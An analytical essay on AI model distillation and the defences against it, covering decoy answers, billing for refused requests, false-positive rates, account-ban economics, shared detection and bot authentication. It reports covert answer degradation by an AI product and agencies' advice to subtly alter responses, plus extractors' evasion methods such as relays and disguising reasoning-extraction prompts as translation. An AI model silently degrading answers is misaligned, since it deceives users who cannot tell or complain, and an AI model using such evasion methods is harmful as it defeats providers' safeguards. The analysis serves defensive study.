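The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies that suspect distillation of their AI models to "subtly alter responses", a kind of decoy meant to make the responses less useful to the campaign.

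There is a reasonable case for altering answers instead of blocking requests. If the provider only alters the answer, software that switches to another pathway after a block gets no error message to react to. Altering an answer also reduces the harm before the answer leaves the provider. A lab that knows some of its data may be bad has to spend money checking all of it.

But the agencies also report that the Chinese companies use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect such countermeasures. A lab can test a program by running it and check a mathematical answer against a known solution. To get past such checks, the provider would have to make changes that even a suspicious expert would miss, and an ordinary customer would almost certainly miss them too.

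A wrongly suspected customer would then receive worse work without knowing it. An accounting firm might build the errors into its clients' tax returns. If the provider refused the request instead, the firm could at least complain or use another model. The provider would also miss complaints from honest customers, which are one of its few ways to learn which alarms were false. With the 31% precision in the earlier invented example, more than two-thirds of the accounts receiving altered answers would be honest.

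Even if the provider correctly identifies a relay, everyone who uses it gets the altered answers, including people who only want help with their work. Altering the answers also might not deter a lab. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to change the incentives behind distillation, even if they make it much more expensive or substantially reduce the quality of the copied models.

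In June 2026, Anthropic tried a related kind of hidden response when it released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that silently downgraded some requests involving advanced AI development. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company had disclosed this in a 319-page safety document, where researchers found it and objected. Within days, Anthropic apologised and promised that flagged requests would visibly switch to an older model, Opus 4.8.

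Anthropic's explanation, which Willison (2026) reproduces, was that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. The company said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly "with very few false positives". If this is right, secrecy may reduce the number of honest customers affected while making the effect worse for each of them. Anthropic decided it had made "the wrong tradeoff". A switch to a weaker model is also milder than the agencies' proposal, since the weaker model is still meant to give a good answer.

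A provider can avoid wrongly suspecting customers by making everyone's answers less useful for extraction. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* describes how Anthropic restricted the movement of Claude's hidden reasoning. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made the original request can reuse the reasoning. API accounts opened since 31 August can't change certain earlier parts of a conversation with two other recent models. These rules don't require the provider to decide who is honest, but they inconvenience customers. Clubic reports that several developers had to change their software.

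### Charging for refused requests

Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has charged for some requests that its filters refuse before Claude writes anything. The company's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?* says failed requests are free, but a refusal technically counts as a successful response. The customer's software receives a reply marked as a refusal, usually with a category and an explanation.

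Anthropic charges for refusals in three of the five categories listed in its *Refusals and fallback*: biological harm, the development of competing AI models, and attempts to make Claude write out its hidden reasoning. Refusals for cyber harm and for a general category remain free. Anthropic says it charges to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that it chose the categories where it measures few false positives.

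The charge for a blocked request is the usual rate for the tokens in its prompt. Suppose an operator keeps rewording a request and gets through once in 100 attempts. The 99 failures used to be free, but the operator now pays for 100 prompts to get one answer. An honest customer who loses one request in 1,000 to a false alarm pays only about 0.1% more per answer. The charge therefore falls mainly on whoever triggers the filter repeatedly. It won't deter someone who uses a stolen card or key, because the victim pays.

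Charging also compensates for a weakness of visible refusals. The category that helps an honest developer see what to fix also helps an extractor see which filter to work around. Anthropic gives it to both, but the charge makes it expensive to collect in bulk.

On the other hand, Anthropic now earns a little money whenever one of these filters wrongly refuses a request, much as Google once earned money from accidental double-clicks. The incentive is probably weak, since the company says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic while trying to stop distillation. But customers who pay for mistaken refusals have good reason to ask how often they happen.

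The money may also be the smallest part of the customer's loss. The refused request still counts towards the account's rate limit, and the customer doesn't get the answer. Customers can have most refused requests switch automatically to another Claude model. After a switch, Anthropic may send the rest of the conversation straight to the substitute for about an hour, so one false alarm can affect many later answers. For refusals over hidden reasoning, Anthropic recommends no substitute model and advises customers to change the prompt, or contact support if that fails.

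### How often do honest customers pay?

If a bank declines a legitimate payment, the shop loses a sale and the customer may switch to another card. A declined payment can't lead to a chargeback, so the bank can measure such mistakes only by letting some suspicious payments through, as Ant did in its live experiment.

In Ant's results, the riskiest 0.5% of payments contained 29.8% of the fraud. If about 0.2% of all payments were fraudulent, as in Dal Pozzolo's European data, roughly 12% of the payments in that group would be fraudulent and 88% would come from honest customers. That many false alarms may be acceptable if the bank only asks for a one-time code, but much less so if it declines the payment.

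Websites' mistakes can also harm people who aren't their customers. Online privacy and security researchers use automated browsers to visit thousands of sites, and bot detectors can't easily tell these browsers from scrapers. Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) measured how often this happens. Between 27 February and 2 March 2026, they visited the home pages of 10,000 popular sites with four undisguised browser configurations: Chromium and Firefox, each with a visible window and without one ("headless").

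| Browser | Share of sites that blocked it |
|---|---|
| Chromium, headless | 15.2% |
| Chromium, with a window | 7.2% |
| Firefox, headless | 6.8% |
| Firefox, with a window | 6.8% |

Gundelach and colleagues attributed 82% of the blocks to bot detection. They confirmed most of these from the marks that protection companies leave in their responses, and inferred the rest from sites that blocked some configurations but not others. Of the sites that blocked only headless Chromium, 75% let it in once the researchers changed the headers that identified it, so these sites blocked the crawler only when it was open about what it was.

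The blocks also distort research. Of the sites that used Cloudflare's infrastructure, 37% blocked at least one of the four browsers, compared with 5.1% of those that used Google's, so the sites missing from a study aren't a random sample. Yet 83% of the 81 earlier measurement papers that the team reviewed didn't report the problem. A site's owner may have wanted to exclude all bots and so wouldn't consider the block a mistake, but it still distorts the results that researchers and their readers rely on.

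The Bamberg figures are based only on explicit error codes. If a site had served a decoy without an error code, the visit would have counted as successful, and the researchers might have analysed false content.

### What is Anthropic's 0.1% a share of?

On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) credited new safeguards with cutting the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes the company's claim that the safety system has "a false positive rate of less than 0.1%", a figure that Clubic and The Tribune repeat. None of the three outlets states what the rate is a percentage of, and the possible meanings differ greatly.

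| If the 0.1% is a share of | What it would mean at most |
|---|---|
| Legitimate requests | A customer who sends 10,000 a day loses about ten of them |
| Refused requests | One refusal in 1,000 is a mistake |
| Legitimate accounts | On a service with a million honest customers, 1,000 are wrongly flagged |

The first reading would be the usual one for a filter that judges requests, but even under that reading, many of the refusals could be mistakes. If one request in 1,000 were an extraction attempt and the filter caught nearly all of them, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would mean that about half of all refusals went to honest customers. The rate also depends on which legitimate requests Anthropic tested. KultureGeek notes that Anthropic measured the published results itself, without an independent audit.

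An average also doesn't show who is affected. *Refusals and fallback* warns that the filter for hidden reasoning may react to a prompt that asks Claude to fill in a "scratchpad" before answering. Many developers learned to write such prompts because they improved earlier models' answers. A company with this instruction in its standard template could have most of its requests refused, while another company has none refused.

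People who train models for legitimate reasons also risk false alarms, since Anthropic acknowledges that harmless machine-learning work can trigger the filter for competing models. *Anthropic начала массово блокировать платящих пользователей при попытках обучения или дообучения* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, describes a possible case. A doctoral student at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology said he had used an openly available model to generate training examples, and Claude to send out the tasks and analyse the results. He said Anthropic's system then moved him from Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 5, ended his sessions and blocked his attempts to run training jobs.

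The story comes only from the student, and Anthropic hadn't commented when iXBT published it. Even if every detail is correct, Anthropic might not count the case as a false positive in its own figures. The student was preparing data to train another model, and Anthropic's terms restrict help with competing models. The error rate therefore depends on whether Anthropic interprets that rule to cover a university project.

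## What does the long contest with scrapers predict?

When a website introduces a defence, it also creates a market for ways past it. Most scrapers and spammers never had to work out how to beat CAPTCHAs, sign-up checks and address block lists themselves, because specialised businesses sold them cheap workarounds. The prices of these services roughly indicate how much each defence adds to a scraper's or spammer's costs.

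### A market for each defence

One of the earliest of these markets sold CAPTCHA solutions. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, studied services that pass each puzzle to a low-paid worker and return the answer within seconds. Retail prices ranged from $1 to $20 per thousand solutions. The researchers argued that a site should judge a CAPTCHA by comparing the price of a solution with the value of what the CAPTCHA protects. At $1 per thousand, each puzzle costs a bot operator a tenth of a cent. That might deter someone who posts junk comments worth less than that, but not someone who wants an account worth several dollars.

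Merchants also began to sell accounts that had already passed the sign-up checks. *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (Thomas, McCoy and colleagues, 2013) tracked 27 merchants of Twitter accounts for ten months. The accounts typically cost a few cents each. While they were active, these merchants registered an estimated 10% to 20% of all the accounts that Twitter later flagged for spam.

More recent prices come from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which University of Cambridge researchers launched in December 2025. It tracks what sellers charge to verify a fake account by text message on each of more than 500 platforms. The seller provides a phone number for long enough to receive one code. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.10 for a British number, $0.26 for an American one and $4.93 for a Japanese one.

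These prices are small compared with what an account can yield. The accounts in Anthropic's February disclosure averaged 670 exchanges each. Over that many exchanges, an American verification adds about 0.04 cents per exchange, and even a Japanese one less than a cent. A usable API account also needs a means of payment, so it would cost more than the verification alone.

Residential proxies get around address block lists, and "antidetect" browsers get around browser fingerprinting by giving each account its own plausible fingerprint. Fingerprint's *6 takeaways from Anthropic's Threat Intelligence Report for fraud and risk teams* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking fraudster whose "fraud account factory" used both, along with commercial CAPTCHA-solving services and automated identity checks, to open accounts on exchanges and marketplaces. The same person also stole working API keys for several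 AI providers by attacking a system that an AI vendor used for automated evaluations. None of this was distillation, but it shows that one person with far fewer resources than an AI lab can combine all of these tools.

### What happens after a takedown?

Thomas and colleagues measured what happens when a platform removes a large part of the supply of accounts for sale. They trained a classifier on the accounts they had bought and used it to identify several million more from the same merchants. Twitter disabled 95% of them. The researchers immediately placed new orders with the largest merchants, and about 90% of the accounts they received were already suspended. When they ordered again two weeks later, just over half were suspended.

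The takedown therefore worked well at first, and the merchants had only partly recovered after two weeks. But by then, a customer who could wait, or who would buy two accounts to get one that worked, could already buy from them again.

In January 2026, Google acted against IPIDEA, a Chinese company behind many apparently separate proxy brands. According to Google's *Disrupting the World's Largest Residential Proxy Network* (2026), Google used legal action to take down domains that controlled the devices in IPIDEA's network, and set Android's built-in protection to remove apps containing IPIDEA's code. Google believed this had reduced the number of available devices by millions. It expected other sellers to lose capacity too, because proxy companies resell access to one another's devices.

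Google's estimate covers only devices, so it doesn't show whether customers had trouble finding addresses or had to pay more for them. A single customer may not need many addresses. Chiapponi and colleagues estimated that the airline scraper they studied used only 20,000 to 60,000. Anthropic found residential proxies in use in the Alibaba case several months after the takedown, so they were still available to extraction campaigns.

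This history suggests that people who extract from model APIs will buy evasion instead of building it, hide among real customers, move to the least guarded route, and adapt after each ban. The 2026 disclosures allow only a rough test of these predictions, because the accused companies dispute them and they cover only the campaigns that providers caught, which may have been less careful than the others.

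### Do labs buy their way in?

Labs that extract from AI models seem, for the most part, to buy their means of access as scrapers do. Anthropic, the NSA, CISA and the FBI all describe labs that buy access from relays. A relay is a more complete product than any that scrapers buy because it combines accounts, payment and network addresses in one working connection, so the lab may never see a CAPTCHA.

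The collection of training data has also become more specialised. In The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found companies developing software to automate distillation and specialist workers preparing training material. Much of this may be legitimate, since distillation isn't illegal and the review wasn't limited to fraudulent accounts.

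But labs have also built some tools themselves, including MiniMax's alleged relay and the systems that, according to the US agencies, switch between pathways and check answers for tampering. Labs may not find such tools for sale because their need for reliable training data is unusual. The prediction therefore seems right about accounts and addresses, but less so about routing and quality control.

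### Do they hide among real customers?

The disclosures strongly support this prediction because relays mix distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) adds that some labs gave Claude the conversations that users had with the labs' own models, and that Xiaomi replayed its users' conversations and coding sessions. These prompts began as real requests, even if the labs sent them again for a different purpose.

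Website scrapers also imitate real visitors, but they usually have to invent the behaviour or copy it from a recording. A lab with a popular chatbot has a continuous supply of genuine questions.

Labs can also avoid querying the model by buying transcripts, as SenseTime allegedly did. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that some of the logs on sale come from legitimate accounts, so the provider sees only ordinary use by a real customer. The provider can't detect the sale by testing the account, its timing or its prompts, because the sale happens later and elsewhere. Buying transcripts goes further than the prediction, since the lab has no traffic to hide.

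### Do they look for the least guarded route?

Anthropic reported in February that operators most commonly set up fraudulent accounts through its educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up organisations, and said it had strengthened verification for all three. Operators would naturally start with such programmes, because companies often make access through them easier or cheaper. The later Alibaba accounts used disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, as one would expect if operators had moved to ordinary sign-ups. But Anthropic doesn't say they had, and different operators may have preferred different routes from the beginning.

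The automatic switching described by the US agencies is better evidence, because the software moves traffic in response to a block. A provider that closes one route may see traffic fall and conclude that the campaign has ended, when the requests are now arriving through a cloud platform.

An older model can also be a weakly guarded route. According to KultureGeek, Anthropic has stopped older models with weaker protections from reading the hidden reasoning of newer ones. Its filter against extraction covers Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Fable 5 and 5.1, but not necessarily less advanced models. This kind of gap probably matters less than it would on a website. A scraper blocked from an airline's main site can get the same fares from an unprotected mobile site, but someone who turns to an older model gets inferior answers, as long as that model can't be used to reach the newer one's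 reasoning.

### Do they adapt after a ban?

The Alibaba campaign moved to a second pool of accounts after Anthropic closed the first, and its size suggests that public exposure didn't stop it either. Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* (2026) reports that Anthropic first accused Alibaba of holding 28.8 million conversations through 25,000 accounts. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) dates that activity from 22 April to 5 June. By September, Anthropic was attributing over 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators affiliated with Alibaba. If the two figures count the same thing, at least 122 million exchanges either came after 5 June or went unnoticed by Anthropic until after its first accusation.

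Operators also change what they ask for. Moonshot first aimed a broad campaign at coding, data analysis and tool use, then later concentrated on reconstructing Claude's reasoning. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic has since blocked requests for hidden reasoning disguised as other tasks, such as translation.

This prediction is so general that it is hard to imagine evidence against it. An operator who disappears may have given up or may have adapted well enough to avoid detection. The nearest thing to a counterexample is OpenAI's July case, in which the company closed the technical weakness as well as the accounts. But OpenAI still has accounts to act against. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, the company detected several campaigns in 2026 and took action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and the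 pace increased significantly over the summer.

### What does an early ban cost the operator?

If banned accounts are so easy to replace, it might seem pointless to ban them. Whether it is depends on how much an operator gets out of each account first. The cost that a ban adds is:

Added cost per million tokens = price of an account / millions of tokens it delivers before the ban

Suppose an account costs $5 and the provider charges $20 per million tokens. Both figures are invented, and the account price is well above what sellers charge for phone verification.

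| Tokens before the ban | Account cost per million tokens | Increase over the $20 token price |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $50 | 250% |
| 1 million | $5 | 25% |
| 10 million | $0.50 | 2.5% |
| 100 million | $0.05 | 0.25% |

Banning accounts ten times sooner raises an operator's account cost per token as much as making accounts ten times more expensive. A provider can compensate for cheap accounts by detecting them faster, but slow bans do almost nothing, because an operator who gets 100 million tokens from each account will hardly notice the cost of replacing it.

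The disclosed campaigns fall across much of this range. If the exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure averaged 2,000 tokens (also an invented figure), each account delivered about 1.3 million tokens, and paying $5 per account would have added roughly 19% to the bill. At the peak of the Alibaba campaign, an average account sent about 860 requests a day, or 72 in two hours. If it were banned after two hours, it would deliver about 143,000 tokens at 2,000 per request, and its $5 price would add about 175% to the bill. But requests from coding software can be much longer. At 20,000 tokens per request, the account would deliver 1.4 million tokens before the ban, and its price would add only about 17%.

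If the operator uses a stolen payment card, someone else pays for the tokens, and the account is the operator's main expense. If the provider bans the account after one million tokens, the operator has paid $5 for what costs an honest customer $20.

Even a large cost increase may not deter a lab. Realtid's *Kina har blivit beroende av att kopiera amerikanska AI-modeller*, which draws on reporting by The Economist, cites estimates that Chinese models are about three to six months behind the best American ones, and that the gap could be almost twice as large without distillation. A lab that believes these estimates would probably pay an extra 25%, or even 250%, to save several months. A relay that sells access to ordinary users is more vulnerable to higher costs, because its customers can choose a cheaper model if the relay raises its prices.

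### What did Anthropic measure in October?

On 12 October Anthropic reported, citing "early evidence", that harvested data had fallen by 90 to 99%. This is the most important evidence against the view that defences only inconvenience operators. The Straits Times quotes a more exact version, in which distillers extracted 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. Anthropic had also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign started.

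The measure was how much of Claude's reasoning distillers obtained on Anthropic's own platform, not the number of campaigns, accounts or ordinary answers collected. If a lab stopped trying to get the reasoning and copied final answers instead, that would count as a success for the defense, even if the lab sent as many requests as before.

The figure can also only include extraction that Anthropic recognises. If some operators disguised theirs successfully, their tokens would drop out of the total and the decline would look larger than it was. KultureGeek points out that operators may have gone to other providers, and that Anthropic acknowledges it hasn't yet faced an extremely sophisticated and persistent attempt against the new system. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that the company doesn't know how long the protections will hold against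 new techniques.

The range is wide, since a 90% reduction leaves distillers with ten times as much as a 99% reduction does. For a campaign the size of Alibaba's, even a 99% reduction may leave enough data to improve a model, because about 1.5 million of the 151 million exchanges would remain. Realtid describes a study in which a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it was trained on 800,000 examples from a stronger model. The comparison is loose because Anthropic measured reasoning tokens, not exchanges.

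### Has anything since confirmed it?

On 20 November, OpenAI published results for similar protections. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes using adaptive automated attackers to try to recover reasoning that a model had generated for an earlier prompt. Their average success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with the updated ones. For reasoning generated in the current request, Asianet Newsable reports corresponding rates of 22.9% and 0.9%.

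If every attempt had the same chance of success, an attacker would now need about 500 attempts to recover a piece of earlier reasoning, up from about two. In practice, some methods work better than others. An average of 0.2% could include one method that works fairly often and many that never do, and a real attacker would soon settle on the one that works.

These results show that OpenAI's protections also performed well, which makes Anthropic's claim more plausible but doesn't confirm it. OpenAI measured how often its own test attacks succeeded, while Anthropic estimated how much data real distillers obtained, and each company evaluated its own protections.

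Accounts from the Chinese AI industry offer some support. unwire.hk's *美國 AI 加強反蒸餾* (2026) relays a 24 November article from the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, which quoted a researcher at a large Chinese technology company. The researcher said a team could once get usable training data in a single distillation attempt but might now need ten, and then had to spend time filtering and cleaning the data. Someone in the AI data business told 36Kr that the defences might affect Chinese model development even more than chip restrictions.

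One usable result in ten attempts would fit the lower end of Anthropic's range well. But the researcher was anonymous, gave a rough impression instead of a measurement, and may not have been talking about Claude. unwire.hk also notes that the original article has been deleted. The researcher's account is still the most valuable evidence since October, because it comes from someone with no apparent reason to overstate an American company's security.

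Zhu Wenjia, who is in charge of post-training large models at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, also said in December that distillation was hard to sustain. According to IT之家's *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏”* (2026), he expects models' reasoning to become less readable as more of it happens in internal calculations instead of text, so the reasoning a lab can obtain will be worth less. Zhu was explaining why ByteDance had decided not to distil, so he had an interest in making distillation sound unattractive. His argument is also about how future models will work, not how well current filters work.

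The evidence suggests that the October protections made hidden reasoning much harder to extract, at least for a couple of months. Merchants began to recover from Twitter's takedown sooner than that. The difference may be that Twitter removed accounts, which merchants could replace, while Anthropic and OpenAI also changed what an account could obtain.

### What can a model provider do that a website can't?

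A scraper usually loses little more than time when its requests fail, but failed attempts can become expensive when every token costs money. In the example above, an operator whose accounts last for one million tokens pays $25 per million, including the cost of the accounts. If only one attempt in ten yields usable data, a million usable tokens cost $250. Lowering the yield multiplies the whole bill, while banning accounts adds only the price of replacing them. Failed attempts are less expensive for operators who use stolen cards or shared subscriptions.

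Training also tends to need a lot of data, because one good answer improves a model very little, whereas a travel agency can profit from a single correct fare. Zhu said that adding several trillion tokens of high-quality distilled data would quickly improve a model. Collecting that much data takes an enormous number of requests, which gives the provider more opportunities to notice.

Narrower projects need much less data. 聯合新聞網's *借美AI練兵！路透揭中國「蒸餾」手法*, which summarises the same Reuters review, reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. At two requests a day, the rate in OpenAI's July case, 100 accounts could collect that many in 25 days. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that an American model has to answer a hard question only once, because the team can keep the example and reuse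 it.

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the benefits of distillation as "very jagged". When a lab has no training process for a skill, it may gain a lot from a small amount of data, but it may gain little for other skills. The need for volume therefore protects a provider better against someone copying a model's general ability than against someone filling one gap.

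A provider's biggest advantage is that it can sell an answer without showing how the model reached it. An airline can't hide its fares from scrapers in the same way, because customers need to see them.

In an internal study, OpenAI tested how much this matters. It trained some copies of a pretrained student model on what users normally see: the final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the model's interactions with tools. It trained others on the same material plus the teacher's exact reasoning. Asianet Newsable reports that the students with the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks, and kept their advantage after further training by reinforcement learning. The visible material may still be useful, since the study measured what the reasoning adds to it. The Shanghai researchers evidently found o1's answers worth using, although OpenAI had hidden that model's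 raw reasoning from the start.

Withholding the reasoning also helps where account detection fails completely, such as when a lab buys a customer's conversation logs. The logs can contain only what the customer received, so they won't include readable reasoning if the provider never sent it in that form.

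## What do shared data, verified identity and the law add?

A lab can still collect ordinary answers when a provider withholds the reasoning, and the provider's own records may contain only part of the evidence against the lab. The lab may also be querying rival providers, paying through a company that serves several of them, or sending its requests through a cloud platform. Card companies have long dealt with evidence scattered this way.

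### What a card network sees that a shop can't

Suppose a thief has 500 stolen card numbers and wants to know which ones still work. The thief tries each one with a $2 purchase at a different online shop. Each shop sees one small order from a new customer, and each bank sees small payments on a few of its cards. The card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, carries the payment requests from the shops' banks to the banks that issued the cards, so it can see that 500 cards were used for similar small purchases within an hour.

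Companies without such a position have to exchange data deliberately. Mastercard keeps a list of merchants whose banks have dropped them for reasons such as excessive fraud, and a bank must check the list before accepting a new merchant. An entry normally stays on the list for five years, so a mistake can do lasting harm to an honest merchant. Advertising companies share a list of data-centre IP addresses through an industry body, the Trustworthy Accountability Group. That list names no individuals, which makes it easier to share, but it won't catch a bot that uses a residential proxy.

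American banks can also tell one another about customers they suspect of laundering money. A federal law protects them from lawsuits over this sharing if they register with the Treasury and keep the information secure. The law covers only financial institutions, so AI companies can't rely on it.

It is hard to tell how much fraud these arrangements prevent, partly because a merchant who expects to fail a check may never apply. But a simple calculation shows how much a second company's opinion could help. In the earlier invented example with 500 colluders among a million accounts, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate had a precision of only 4%. Each flag from such a detector multiplies the odds of extraction by 0.90/0.01, or 90. If another provider has a detector of the same quality, and it flags the same customer, then:

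Odds after two flags = (500 / 999,500) × 90 × 90 ≈ 4

Odds of four to one mean a precision of about 80%. This assumes that the two providers can recognise the same customer in both sets of records and that their mistakes are unrelated. But a company that compares AI models for its clients sends the same test questions to every provider, so all their detectors may flag it for the same reason.

Shared records can also reveal mistakes, which is why the researchers in the honeypot study checked the scraper's addresses against other airlines' bookings.

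### What model providers share

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information to detect distillation, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). They do this through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. The Forum lists information sharing as one of its three core mandates.

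Customers' requests don't pass through the Forum, so it can't see activity across companies the way a card network can. It can combine only what its members choose to send, and they can send only what they have noticed themselves or what another member has told them to look for.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI called for a wider effort to correlate activity across model providers, cloud platforms and API aggregators. They said Chinese companies spread out their operations so that no single company would detect them. For example, they list Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the models Moonshot used, so evidence about Moonshot may be in the records of four American developers.

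Each type of company would contribute something different.

| Company | What it can usually see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Prompts, answers and its own accounts | Who is behind a reseller's requests |
| Cloud platform | The customer's billing details and other cloud use | The customer's accounts elsewhere |
| Aggregator | One user's requests to several companies' models | Accounts opened directly with those companies |
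| Payment company | Cards used at all the providers it serves | What the customer asked the model |

An aggregator is in the position most like a card network's, but it earns money from the traffic it would be reporting. A model provider could require each reseller to attach a stable pseudonym to every user's requests. The provider could then see, for example, that one person had sent 50,000 requests, without learning that person's name. A dishonest reseller could still invent new pseudonyms for the same user.

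### The limits that competition and privacy law set

Card issuers share information about thieves, but when an AI company warns others about a suspected extractor, the suspect is often a competitor. US antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include an agreement among rivals to refuse a customer. The US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise concerns, but they were mainly considering technical data such as malware signatures.

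A provider would therefore probably be safer sharing a prompt template or an unusual handshake than a list of companies to ban. Each recipient could look for the pattern in its own traffic and decide for itself how to respond. This would also limit the damage from mistakes. If providers automatically copied each other's bans, a university project that one of them mistook for a competitor would lose access to them all.

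European data-protection law accepts fraud prevention as a legitimate reason to process personal data, but a company may still share only what is necessary. Prompts would be especially difficult to share because a relay's traffic may include medical questions or confidential documents from people who have nothing to do with distillation.

Payment cards are easier to compare, but replacing each number with a hash doesn't hide it well. A 16-digit card number typically begins with eight digits that identify the issuer and ends with a digit calculated from the others. Someone who knows the issuer has only ten million possible numbers to hash and compare. Private set intersection, a cryptographic technique, avoids this by letting two companies find the cards they have in common without revealing the rest.

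### Checking customers at sign-up

Providers would depend less on such comparisons if they knew who their customers were. They can ask for a phone number, a government identity document or proof that a company exists. The cheapest checks do little, since an operator can receive a verification code at an American phone number for about 25 cents. Checking what kind of customer someone is doesn't necessarily work either, since Anthropic found fraudulent accounts in its educational and security research programmes.

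A fee would be harder to avoid. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) mentions a $100 payment as one condition that an organisation vetting bots might set. The table shows what this fee would have cost in two disclosed cases if every account had paid it and made only the requests shown.

| Activity | Accounts | Total fees | Fee per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's February disclosure | 24,000 | $2.4 million | about 15 cents |
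| July spike at OpenAI | 4,000 | $400,000 | $25 |

The fee falls most heavily on operators who use each account very little, and rate limits and per-account scores are most likely to miss these same operators. A well-funded lab might still pay $2.4 million, and an operator using stolen cards would again pass the cost to someone else. The fee would also deter some students and hobbyists. If the provider credited it towards future usage, regular customers would lose nothing, but many people who only want to try the model would still stay away.

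Requiring identity documents could limit the number of accounts more directly. If each document could open only one account, 24,000 accounts would need 24,000 documents. An operator could forge some of them or pay people to register. The requirement would also exclude honest people who have no suitable document, come from a country whose documents the provider doesn't accept, or don't want to give an AI company a copy of their passport. Requiring customers to be registered companies would exclude most individual developers.

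Even a perfect identity check shows only who opened the account. The owner can then rent out the API key, or sell the conversations, as some legitimate account holders reportedly do.

### What a bot's signature proves

Websites have a similar problem with bots' names. A site's robots.txt file can set different rules for different crawlers, but it relies on them to identify themselves honestly and to obey. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested whether bots obey, using traffic to 36 websites at their university. On one busy site, they posted three increasingly strict versions of the file for two weeks each. The bots complied less as the rules became stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. Some of the apparent disobedience may have come from other bots using a respectable crawler's name.

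Web Bot Auth, a proposed set of internet standards, would make bots' names harder to fake. A bot's operator publishes a public key under its own domain name, and the bot signs each request with the matching private key. The website can use the public key to check the signature but not to create one. A valid signature shows that someone with the operator's private key signed the request, and that nobody has since changed the parts it covers.

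This would stop an unknown scraper from posing as a well-known crawler, but it wouldn't make the crawler obey robots.txt. It also wouldn't show what the operator intends to do with the page or whether the operator is acting for someone else.

A model API already links each request to an account, so a signature would add less there. It would mainly make credentials harder to steal. Anyone who sees a request can copy the API key in it, but the private key used for signing stays on the customer's system, though a thief who breaks in may still be able to steal it. Signatures would not stop a relay, which could register its own key and validly sign every request it forwards.

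### Proving that a bot is approved without naming it

Signatures also let websites track each bot and discriminate between operators. Rescorla and Barnes worry about the effects of this on the open web, and propose showing only that a bot belongs to an approved group. Their system works in four steps:

1. The bot's operator registers with an organisation called an anchor, which checks that the operator meets its published policy. The policy might require a registered company or ownership of a domain.
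2. The anchor gives the bot a signed endorsement that it can use at many websites.
3. At a new website, the bot uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it has a valid endorsement without revealing which one. The proof includes a code that depends on the endorsement, the website and the current time period. If the bot tries to register again during that period, the code will be the same and the website can refuse.
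4. The website, or a company acting for it, issues an anonymous credential with a usage limit. The bot presents this on later visits.

The website can therefore limit each bot's requests without knowing whose bot it is. But it can't put a particular bot on a deny list, audit its behaviour or connect its visits unless it uses other information, such as the bot's network address. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that an operator can collect many credentials if registration is cheap. The July 2026 draft is at an early stage. They warn that nobody has yet done much security analysis, and that an existing design for one component seems to omit the website's identity from the code in step 3.

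Full anonymity would be a poor fit for a model provider, because the provider has to connect a ring's accounts to find it. The method might be more useful for an aggregator that doesn't want to reveal its customers. Each customer could prove to the model provider that an anchor had vetted them, and the provider could give each one a separate limit. If the provider issued all the credentials itself, a customer couldn't get a new limit by joining another aggregator with the same endorsement. Nobody appears to have tried this, and it wouldn't distinguish a relay from the people behind it.

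### hiQ and Bright Data: scraping public pages

A provider that can identify an operator can also sue it. The best-known American precedents on scraping concern pages that anyone can visit. hiQ Labs, a data analytics company, copied public profiles from LinkedIn, which ordered it to stop. hiQ then sued to prevent LinkedIn from using several laws against it, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), an anti-hacking law that forbids accessing a computer "without authorization".

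A district court temporarily stopped LinkedIn from blocking hiQ, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the order in 2019. Proskauer's *Taking Cue from the Supreme Court's Van Buren Decision* says the Supreme Court sent the case back in 2021 for the Ninth Circuit to reconsider in light of *Van Buren*. In that case, the Supreme Court asked whether the gates to a computer system were up or down. According to Mondaq's *Data Scraping in hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit applied this test to systems that require authorisation, put public websites in a separate category, and sided with hiQ again in April 2022.

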